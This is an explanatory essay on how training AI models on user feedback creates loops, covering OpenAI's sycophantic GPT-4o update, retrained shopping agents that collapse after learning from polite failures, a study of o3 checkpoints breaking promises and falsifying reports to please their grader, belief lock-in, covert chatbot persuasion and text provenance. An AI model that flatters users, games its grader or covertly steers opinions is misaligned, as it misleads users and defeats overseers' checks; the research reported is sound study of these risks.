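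OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update combined changes that OpenAI had tested separately, including some to how it used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

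Harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are

- 0.8 − 0.3w for the honest answer
- 0.6 + 0.3w for the flattering answer.

The flattering answer wins once w, the weight on approval, is above one third. Two changes that each gave approval a weight of 20% would each pass if tested separately, but together they would raise the weight to 40%, and the flattering answer would win. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's explanation gave no weights.

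### Good test results and a decision to launch

The update did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, and in A/B tests with a small number of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI had tried several candidates and that one, known internally as HH, stood out. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return the next day.

According to OpenAI, some of the experts who try out new models by hand felt that the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in these tests. But the newspaper's sources say the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to flatter people and prolong conversations, and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI launched the update because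 of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Approval therefore influenced the result both as part of the reward during training and by helping OpenAI choose which candidate to release. Even if OpenAI had removed thumbs-up ratings from training, approval would still have influenced that choice. In effect, the A/B test was a round of curation in which users chose between whole models instead of single answers.

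OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained about the flattery. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the problem. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

People in the A/B test liked the model that others publicly mocked a few days later. The two groups may have differed, since the loudest critics on social media are not typical users. They also judged the model under different conditions. Someone who enjoys a compliment in one answer may find it insulting after reading the compliments the model gives everyone else. Live use exposed the flattery quickly because it was obvious and people could compare screenshots. They could not have spotted a false booking confirmation this way.

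### How strong the evidence about GPT-4o is

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said that each of the changes may have contributed. It suspected that memory made the effects worse in some cases but had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH concluded that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. The clearest test would be to train the same model without the extra signal and compare the two, but OpenAI did not report such a comparison in its explanation.

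The version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. The extra thumbs signal cannot explain the earlier flattery because it arrived only with the April update. However, OpenAI already used thumbs-up ratings in other ways, so they may still have contributed.

The extra signal was therefore probably one cause, but probably not the only one. The incident is better evidence that user approval failed as a release test, because OpenAI relied on users in the test liking the model and had to withdraw the update within days.

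### What OpenAI has said since

OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In August 2025, it wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. The announcement does not explain what changed. OpenAI also wrote that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

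Return visits measure something that a quick click misses, since people tend to abandon a tool that keeps failing them, but HH had also done well on return visits. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and that an internal memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI therefore still had a commercial reason to favour models that people enjoy talking to.

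OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a more specific remedy, which was to score responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and use the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses became 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users. OpenAI does not say whether the tests used the same scoring method as the training. If they did, part of the improvement could come from the model learning to score well without becoming less sycophantic.

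OpenAI continued to train on users' reactions elsewhere in the product. GPT-5 has a router that chooses which model answers each request, and OpenAI trains it on users' preferences, their switches between models and measured correctness. A wrong choice may waste time or produce a weaker answer, but the router cannot flatter users directly because it does not write the answers. OpenAI also uses feedback for testing. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on hallucinations, or invented facts, in cases that users flagged. This is less risky because users only choose which answers OpenAI examines, and OpenAI does not have to measure success by their approval.

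Reward signals can also spread a habit that no user asked for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward for a "nerdy" personality setting led later models to mention goblins even when that setting was off.

### Polite customers and nightly training

Misleading approval can also make a model worse without teaching it to manipulate anyone. Kongsilp's nightly retraining experiments show this over many more rounds of training, in 127 simulated "lives" of 14 days to a year each. The agents were small Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights, and nightly training changed only a small adapter.

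Most lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where an exam of 50 unseen tasks measured progress. When the judge that chose the training examples knew the true outcome of each purchase, the average score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. Agents that judged their own attempts reached 55 by day seven but fell to 27 by day 14. In five lives that each lasted a year, agents could see the customer's comments when they judged their own work. Their average score peaked at 52 in the first week and was 5 at the end of the year.

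Polite exchanges misled the judge that relied on customers' reactions. In one, a customer wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the agent bought nothing. The customer thanked it warmly for trying and left. The judge gave this reaction the highest score, and the agent trained on the failed attempt that night.

The three lives that collapsed with this judge had each learned from only one to three such failures on the first night. Their scores fell to between 0 and 3 because the agents had largely stopped buying anything. After that, almost all their attempts failed. Some customers thanked them anyway, and the judge accepted more failures for training. In the end, at least 96% of the attempts these agents had learned from were failures.

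This loop also contributes to the rank correlation of −0.81 between failures among the training examples and final scores. Kongsilp notes that this correlation is partly circular, since an agent that has already collapsed has only failures to learn from. The first night allows a cleaner comparison, because all the agents began at about the same level. Among the 20 WebShop lives whose judge read customers' reactions, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended with scores of 3 or below. Of the other 13, one never learned from anything and ended at 6, and the remaining 12 all ended at 28 or above.

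The improved judge first checked for a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier judge. But it also rejected more genuine approval, which left its agents with about two training examples a day, while agents judged by the true outcome had about 20. The shortage may explain why the scores of the improved judge's agents declined by day 60, but Kongsilp did not test this.

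### When the customer cannot know

Reading customers' reactions more accurately did not help on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, where 80% of the conversations the judge accepted were failures the customer could not see. One customer asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights, and the agent failed to do it. The customer thanked the agent and said that was all they needed, and the judge accepted the attempt with 99% confidence.

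Kongsilp trained agents for 30 days on airline and retail tasks and also tested them on telecom tasks, which they never practised. The table shows the percentage of test tasks that the larger agents completed, averaged over three lives.

| Tasks | True outcome: first day | True outcome: day 30 | Customer reactions: first day | Customer reactions: day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 28 | 35 | 25 | 2 |
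| Retail | 11 | 6 | 11 | 3 |
| Telecom | 32 | 10 | 33 | 8 |

The telecom score also fell when agents learned only from true successes, so misleading thanks from customers cannot explain the whole decline. Most of those successes came from airline tasks, so the training may have narrowed the agents' skills. On airline tasks, agents trained on true outcomes improved, while those trained on customer reactions almost stopped completing tasks. This is the clearest evidence that training on customer reactions does harm, but the airline test had only 20 tasks.

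Kongsilp wrote the rules for the polite WebShop customers and built the improved judge after seeing how those customers affected the earlier one, so the improved judge's success with them is not an independent test. The τ²-bench customers came from a benchmark that other researchers designed, so the 80% figure is more persuasive evidence of what happens when customers can't check the result. Neither experiment shows how often real customers thank an agent for unfinished work.

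### Siding with the grader

The agents in Kongsilp's study imitated failures that someone had accepted. A more capable model might learn to work out what its rater rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, looked for this in unreleased checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model. The checkpoints came from a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Here the rater was a grader, an automatic process that scores the model's work.

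A model that follows its grader and one that follows its developer behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants, so they are hard to tell apart. Højmark and colleagues distinguished them by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on invented articles, memos and similar documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped these preferences. The documents described the preferences but not how AI models behave, so the copies could not simply imitate an example.

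Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although they needed it to finish. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
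| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed the leadership would have broken its promise more often in the second case. The late checkpoint broke it less often, and by a much wider margin than the early one. Its rate of 87% was close to its rate before it read any of the documents, so the belief that the grader rewarded honesty caused the larger change. The late checkpoint could evidently keep its promise, but doing so depended heavily on what it believed would earn a reward. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, gave a similar result.

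The researchers also tested the model on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests and four checkpoints, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users, OpenAI's leadership or invented European rules. When the conflict was between two of these other sources, its choices changed comparatively little. The trend was clear in some tests and mixed in others. Højmark and colleagues found that several explanations, including that later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, did not account well for the rise.

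Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open model.

The o3 results do not show that thumbs-up ratings would have the same effect. The grader in the documents scored code automatically, and the checkpoints were not the model OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might reason about its grader in coding tasks but rely on simpler habits in ordinary chat, such as saying what usually satisfies people. Those habits would be easier to detect, because the model would flatter nearly everyone. A model that worked out what each person wanted to hear would be harder to catch, because it could behave well with any tester who seemed to want honesty.

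## When the model also changes its users

Suppose the woman with the hospital bill asks a chatbot whether hospitals give in to letters like hers, and it replies that they usually do. A month later, in another conversation, she mentions this as something she knows. If the developer trains on that conversation, her message looks like new evidence from a person, although the claim came from an earlier checkpoint. In this third loop, people adopt a fact, an opinion or a word from the model and repeat it in later conversations as if it were their own.

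### Predictions that change the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of models that alter the data they later learn from. In one example, a bank predicts which borrowers will default and charges higher interest to those it considers risky. The higher payments make those borrowers more likely to default.

Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank predicted no risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the actual default rate. The bank first predicts 10%, sets its interest rates accordingly, and sees 15% default. It retrains on this result and predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. The prediction keeps rising towards 20%, where 20% of borrowers default and retraining no longer changes the prediction. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at this point performatively stable.

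Retraining settles here because each round halves the remaining gap. If each point of predicted risk added more than one point of real risk, the gap would grow instead. The general condition for settling is

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how much the data can change when the model's parameters change by one unit. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change, and γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards. Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is below 1, repeated retraining brings every starting model to the same stable one. In the bank example, with squared error as the loss, γ/β is 1 and ε is one half.

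If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. For example, if an app predicts which of two roads will be clear and every driver takes that road, it jams. The retrained app then recommends the other road, which jams in turn, and the recommendations alternate forever. The theorem requires a loss that curves upwards everywhere, and a large language model's loss doesn't. The theorem therefore explains how such loops work but doesn't guarantee that a chatbot's loop will settle.

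### Stable but not good

At 20%, the bank's predictions are correct, but its own interest rates cause half of the defaults. The predictions would also pass a test on new data, because the new data already include the effect of the predictions.

Choosing the model with the lowest error would not solve this either, as another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples shows. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance of heads by a quarter of a point. Retraining settles at a forecast of 76.7%, which matches the actual chance of heads. But a forecast of 90% has the lowest average squared error, even though heads then comes up only 80% of the time, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A developer who cares only about prediction error could therefore reduce it by pushing people towards more predictable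 behaviour.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, showed that retraining can settle even when the model's influence is strong. Something independent of the model must also affect the outcome, and training must penalise large predictions. In his example, a video site predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions. Let s be the watch time that comes from a video's quality, b the extra watch time for each unit of prediction, and δ the strength of the penalty. If b is between 0 and 1 + δ, the prediction settles at

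s / (1 + δ − b).

The final ranking follows quality when promotion helps all videos equally, but it can be wrong when promotion helps some more than others. With δ = 4, a video with s = 1 that gains nothing from promotion ends with a score of 0.2, while one with s = 0.8 and b = 2 ends with about 0.27. The worse video therefore ranks higher, and further retraining doesn't change the order.

### Counting the same belief twice

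In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to beliefs. They propose that chatbots and users can reinforce each other's views until a whole population holds a false belief that new evidence can hardly change.

In the mathematical model, each user tries to estimate an unknown number, such as the share of disputed bills that hospitals reduce. In every round, each user makes a new, imprecise observation and combines all their observations so far with the chatbot's latest estimate. The chatbot combines its own observations with the users' estimates. Users and the chatbot give more weight to estimates held with more confidence, and combining two independent estimates produces one held with more confidence than either.

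The user's and the chatbot's estimates are not independent. Suppose a user bases an estimate on 10 observations, and the chatbot learns that estimate and later repeats it to her. If she takes this as separate confirmation, she becomes as confident as if she had made 20 observations. The chatbot then learns from her increased confidence, and the same 10 observations are counted again.

People and chatbots usually give someone else's view less weight than their own. Qiu and colleagues record these weights in a trust matrix. With one chatbot and two users, it looks like this:

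| Who is learning | Weight on the chatbot | Weight on user 1 | Weight on user 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| User 1 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |
| User 2 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |

λ₁ represents how strongly training follows each user, and λ₂ how much each user trusts the chatbot. The users do not talk to each other, so the weights between them are zero.

If N is the number of users plus the chatbot, a belief that passes from the users to the chatbot and back returns with its confidence multiplied by

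(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. With weights of 0.05, only a quarter of the confidence comes back on each round trip, so the echo dies out. With weights of 0.2, the confidence quadruples each time.

Qiu and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the truth if the product is at most 1 and don't if it is above 1. Above 1, confidence grows exponentially while real observations arrive at a constant rate, so early errors soon outweigh all later evidence. In their numerical tests, the estimates reached the truth with a product of 0.9 and settled on a false value with a product of 1.1 in all 15 runs. At exactly 1, the estimates still moved towards the truth, but the group became overconfident.

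### How low the threshold really is

With a million users, the formula requires a weight of only 0.001 on each side, but it assumes that the chatbot adds up its users' confidence without giving each user less weight as their number grows. Qiu and colleagues caution that trust in each person usually falls as a group gets larger. If the chatbot averages its users' views instead, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the condition for lock-in becomes λ₂ > 1, which means users would have to trust the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues did not estimate either weight for a real chatbot.

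Qiu and colleagues also assume in their lock-in model that no one notices the double counting. They say that fact-checking, and abilities that a language model acquires without human data, could prevent lock-in. Hardt's more reassuring result depends on outside evidence having the same influence in every round. In the lock-in model, that influence shrinks because confidence in old beliefs keeps growing.

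There is some evidence that people treat a chatbot's view as independent of their own. In experiments that Tomaino (2026) describes in *From People to Prompts*, participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to their belief that an AI's position is fixed. That belief is reasonable for a checkpoint in use, since a conversation does not change its weights, but wrong for a series of checkpoints trained on users' conversations.

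### A simulation with 100 agents

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to play 100 people and an "authority" they consulted. The agents began with opinions on one of four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline would benefit future generations. In each round, the authority read opinions from the group and chose one to endorse. Each agent then reconsidered its opinion, following instructions on how much to trust the authority.

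In another model, every opinion was a number from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the group converged near 0.1 or 0.9. On whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had betrayed her ideals by not retiring earlier, the agents began in two opposed camps with an overall average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. Repeated runs with different starting opinions also ended at extremes.

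The set-up made this outcome likely. Agents were told that the authority was an expert, that they "must take a unambiguous stance" and that they should not call the issue complex. The authority had to choose among existing opinions, and no new evidence entered after the start. A group that keeps copying its own members tends to lose opinions for the same reason that a model retrained on its own samples loses rare idioms. The simulation also involved no training; the authority only read the opinions in its prompt. The simulation illustrates how a trusted intermediary could make a group more uniform, but it is poor evidence that real users would behave this way.

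### Users' messages around GPT updates

For evidence from real users, the researchers used WildChat, a dataset of conversations from a website that gave visitors access to OpenAI's models. They had 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users over a year. During that year the site switched to newer versions of its models, and the researchers could study three of these switches, two for GPT-3.5 Turbo and one for GPT-4.

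They used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, such as "climate change", and grouped related concepts into the branches of a tree. To measure the diversity of a set of messages, they considered pairs of concepts from it and found the smallest branch that contained both. If T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and R is the average of T divided by the size of that branch, the score is

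1 − log R / log T.

The score is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are all the same. In a tree of a million concepts, an R of 1,000 gives a score of 0.5. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

On this measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches, and each change was statistically significant. Over the whole year, diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. For the later GPT-3.5 switch, three other measures showed no significant change, and a fourth, which measured how evenly messages were spread over topics, suggested a rise. Among light users of the site, diversity tended to be higher for those who had used it more. The researchers suggest that some people discover new uses over time, while those who find the chatbot less useful leave.

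The paper's main table gives the direction and statistical significance of these changes but not their size. A separate analysis of the most active 1% of users gives a rough idea of the size. After adjustment for the date, the user's language and other differences, diversity was lower on all six measures following an update, though only two of the results were significant. For those two, each update lowered the score by about 0.1, which would be a small effect if the scores are in standard deviations, as they appear to be.

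### Other explanations for the falls

The researchers looked for abrupt changes because most other influences on users change gradually. They also point out that rival companies did not release their models on the same dates. But neither argument rules out the possibility that the update itself caused the changes. A new version has a different style, refuses different requests and is better at different tasks, so people may immediately start asking it different things. That could happen even if OpenAI had never trained on user chats. Two of the three versions also have the same January date in their names, so if the site adopted them at about the same time, one outside event could have affected both.

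Visitors to a free copy of ChatGPT on another website are probably not typical users. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that looked mostly like automated use, but they could not make the remaining visitors representative. The analysis of heavy users included only 181 to 272 people, depending on the measure.

The weakest part of the argument concerns the training data. The conversations reached OpenAI through its API, and the company does not train on API content by default. Qiu and colleagues accept that OpenAI may not have used these conversations, but argue that this doesn't matter if WildChat's users resemble ChatGPT's users in general, because the new versions would have learned from similar people. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether, or how much, users' chats shaped these particular updates.

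Even a real fall in diversity would not show that anyone's beliefs had changed, because a person who asks about fewer political subjects may hold the same opinions as before. The study gives a reason to look for the loop but does not establish that it exists. A developer could test for the loop much more directly by training one version of a model with recent chats and one without, then assigning users to them at random.

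### Eight weeks of covert argument

The loop also depends on chatbots changing what people think. They can do this in conversations designed to persuade. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than world-championship debaters and professional canvassers. But most everyday conversations with chatbots have other purposes.

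Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot to test this. After 3,160 American voters had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups. For one group, the chatbot was instructed to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot for eight weeks, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

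| Measure of opinion | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Three questions about basic income, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Support for a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for the percentage points | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert effect was barely statistically significant on the three questions, using a one-sided test, and was not significant on support for the payment. The effect was small partly because basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy.

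The rarity of covert arguments does not fully explain their small effect. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations for people who received a covert argument because of the experiment. Users whose earlier conversations offered more openings received over twice as many covert arguments as those with few openings, but their opinions moved no further. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time.

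This is evidence against rapid lock-in through passing remarks. Suppose a one-point change in the chatbot's position moves users by b points, and retraining then moves the chatbot by the same b points. As in the bank example, the loop multiplies the original change by 1/(1 − b). It adds only about 5% to the change if b is 0.05, but doubles it if b is 0.5.

However, the experiment tested a different kind of influence from the one in the lock-in hypothesis. The chatbot argued against people's opinions, while a feedback loop would often return opinions they already held. People may accept agreement more readily than opposition, and sycophantic models often agree with them. The instructions were also deliberately restrained, and the participants knew they were in a study. The experiment lasted eight weeks, but people may use a chatbot for years.

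New beliefs can also be reversible. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), chatbots argued for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The chatbots could raise belief as well as lower it, but later corrections undid the increase. In the lock-in model, corrections stop working once confidence is high enough, but participants showed no such resistance after one conversation.

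### Words that people pick up

The best evidence that people adopt something from chatbots concerns vocabulary. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve", "meticulous" and "showcase", which soon became more common in scientific writing. That increase alone is weak evidence that people adopted the words, because authors can paste in chatbot text. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a human–computer interaction conference, adds that a change in vocabulary can also reflect a change in who is writing. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), a study of news writing, cautions that detecting such words does not show whether human language itself has changed.

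Unscripted speech is a better test, since people choose most of their words as they talk. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022, using about 11 million words from each period. Words associated with AI became moderately more common overall, while their synonyms barely changed. Use of "delve" rose by 47%, but the word was so rare that this could be chance. "Crucial" and "realm" became less common. The researchers left open whether AI caused the overall rise.

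*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) used far more data, with a revised version covering 824,634 largely spontaneous podcast episodes up to April 2026. To estimate how often people would have used each word ChatGPT favoured if it had not been released, the researchers combined other words whose use had followed the same pattern before the release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology episodes than expected. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common.

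They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute distraction, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. Because the chatbot's words were chosen at random, the experiment is good evidence of cause and effect, although it shows an effect lasting minutes, not years.

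By early 2026, "delve" had fallen to 15% below its expected level in science and technology podcasts, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than expected. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid "delve" once it became known as an AI word, and newer OpenAI models also use it less. People can therefore resist the loop when they notice a model's habits, but most of those habits are less well known than "delve".

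Yakura and colleagues conclude that developers can no longer treat human language as an independent reference for training. Their evidence covers only a few words, but the concern applies to any reference data that people wrote after they began using chatbots. In the earlier example, the model's share of letters opening with "Dear" levelled off at 62% when half of its training data was human writing and people kept using that opening 60% of the time. If people instead move half of the way from 60% to the model's share, the model levels off at 64% and people at 62%. If they move nine tenths of the way, the model levels off at 80% and people at 78%.

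In all three cases, the model ends up exactly two points above current human writing. A developer comparing the two would see the same difference whether people had changed a great deal or not at all, and would need older human text to tell these cases apart.

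## Recording and detecting where training text came from

To identify older human text, a developer has to know who wrote each passage in the training data and when. A provenance record holds this information and lists the models later trained on the passage. Developers can record provenance as data arrives or try to infer it afterwards from the text, but inference is much less reliable.

### What a full record would hold

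For the conversation about the hospital bill, a full record might contain the following entries.

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Author of each passage | The user wrote the requests, the hospital wrote the bill, and the model wrote both drafts |
| Checkpoint | Checkpoint A wrote the drafts, with its settings and the date |
| Consent | The training setting was on; the user rated the second draft; she opted out a month later |
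| Filters | The conversation passed the spam and duplicate filters; software removed a name and an account number |
| Direct uses | Checkpoint B imitated the second draft; reward model R learned from the choice between the drafts |
| Indirect uses | Checkpoint C learned from text by B; checkpoint D learned from R's scores |

Indirect uses are the hardest to record. Checkpoint C never processes the woman's conversation, but her preference for a mild letter may influence it through B. A developer can trace this only if it records which datasets trained each checkpoint and which checkpoint generated each synthetic dataset. It can then follow these links forwards from a conversation to find every model it may have influenced, or backwards from a faulty model to find the data and earlier models that may have caused the fault.

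### Where the record breaks

A chat log doesn't always show who wrote a message, because users paste in text from other chatbots. The developer cannot see a rival company's logs to check whether the text came from there, and copying plain text removes any label attached to the original.

Edited answers have more than one author. If a user changes a date and two sentences in a letter the model wrote and pastes it back, neither "human" nor "model" is the right label for the whole text. A code editor can record each change because the programmer and the model work on the same file. A chatbot company can only compare the pasted letter with its own earlier replies, which fails if the user has rewritten the letter thoroughly.

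Removing identifiers from a conversation protects the user, but if this cuts the link to the user's account, the company can no longer find the conversation if the user withdraws permission. The company could instead replace the account name with a code, but anyone with the list matching codes to accounts could then identify the user.

Reward models cause a different problem, because training combines all the users' choices in the same weights. If a developer trains a reward model on 100,000 choices between two drafts, and the model then gives a new letter a score of 0.7, the record can list every choice but not how much any one of them contributed to that score.

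### Detecting model-written text

A developer with no record of where text came from can try to recognise model-written passages by their statistics. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues explain in *SynthSentry* (2026) that many detectors rely on such text being unusually predictable to other language models. DetectGPT, for example, makes small changes to a passage and measures how much less probable it becomes. Binoculars compares how predictable the passage is to two closely related models, which helps to correct for unusual subjects.

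Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if model-written text is rare. Suppose 5% of 10,000 passages are synthetic, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of human passages. It flags

- 0.90 × 500 = 450 synthetic passages
- 0.05 × 9,500 = 475 human passages.

About 51% of the flags are therefore wrong. If half the passages were synthetic, only about 5% of the same detector's flags would be wrong.

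Filtering with this detector could still be worthwhile. Deleting every flagged passage would cut the synthetic share from 5% to about 0.6%, but it would also remove 5% of the human text. That loss does more harm if the false alarms concentrate on particular kinds of writing. Myakala and colleagues warn that they could concentrate on writing by non-native speakers and texts in plain language, but did not test this.

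A developer can also estimate the synthetic share of a whole corpus without knowing which flags are right. With these error rates, the estimate is

(share of passages flagged − 0.05) / 0.85.

In the example, the detector flags 9.25% of the passages, which gives the correct synthetic share of 5%. But if its real false-alarm rate on this type of text is 8%, the same calculation will give a synthetic share of 3.5% for a corpus with no synthetic text.

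### SynthSentry

SynthSentry, the tool that Myakala and colleagues built, scores a whole corpus or a batch of documents before training. It uses three measurements:

- the variety of the vocabulary, which tends to be lower in synthetic text
- how quickly word sequences become rarer from the most common to the least common, since synthetic text tends to contain fewer rare ones
- how much three small language models disagree about the predictability of each document, since they tend to disagree less about synthetic text.

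The tool compares these measurements, f, with their averages μ in a reference sample of human text from before generative AI became common. The score is

s = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)],

where Σ describes how the measurements normally vary and how they are correlated. If they were uncorrelated and differed from the human average by 2, 1 and 2 standard deviations, the score would be √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. A score above a chosen threshold marks the corpus as suspicious.

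One test compared 12 human documents with 12 from each of four small generators, the largest with about 135 million weights. Depending on the generator, a randomly chosen synthetic document scored higher than a randomly chosen human one 81% to 97% of the time. In another test, the combined score had a rank correlation of 0.930 with the true synthetic share, while vocabulary alone had 0.969. The synthetic text in that test consisted of repetitive hand-written templates, which a vocabulary measure detects easily.

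The false-alarm rate depended heavily on how the researchers set the threshold. They aimed for a 5% rate and compared a threshold based on the 15 documents in the reference sample with one based on repeated sampling from a separate set of 100 documents.

| Type of text | False alarms, 15 documents | False alarms, separate set of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| General web prose | 10.0% | 4.4% |
| News | 0% | 5.6% |
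| Encyclopaedic | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Legal contracts | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Clinical notes | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Source code | 7.8% | 6.7% |

The second method worked much better, but every type except source code came from templates, and real contracts and clinical notes vary more.

Myakala and colleagues also tested whether deleting the most suspicious batches helps a model learn. They trained a small model on eight invented facts mixed with synthetic text. The model learned at least seven of the facts without any filtering, so filtering could improve little. When they deleted 75% of the batches, they also lost two or three of the facts. They did not test text from models that had repeatedly trained on model-written text, so nobody yet knows whether SynthSentry can detect the kind of data that leads to model collapse.

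SynthSentry would be hard to use on chat logs. Short messages contain too little text to judge one by one, and there is no large sample of people's requests to modern chatbots from before those chatbots existed. SynthSentry does keep a record of each run, which includes the threshold, a digital fingerprint of the reference sample, the versions of the scoring models, the reasons for each flag and the role of the person who approved the decision. An auditor could use this record to find out why a developer discarded a batch.

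### Watermarks

A company can make its own model's text easier to recognise by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding words determine a random division of the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the model chooses green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green tokens.

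If half of all tokens are green, ordinary text of T tokens should contain about T/2 green ones. For a text with g green tokens, the test calculates

z = (g − T/2) / (½√T).

With 130 green tokens out of 200, z is about 4.2. Ordinary text would reach that value by chance about once in 90,000 tests. Short replies are harder to test, and so is text that leaves little choice of words, such as standard code. Thorough rewriting can remove the pattern.

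*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) calls text "radioactive" if it leaves detectable traces in models trained on it. The paper reports that watermarked text leaves clear traces after fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), while traces of ordinary model-written text are hard to detect in realistic conditions. A model fine-tuned on watermarked text slightly favours the watermark's green tokens, even though its developer never added a watermark.

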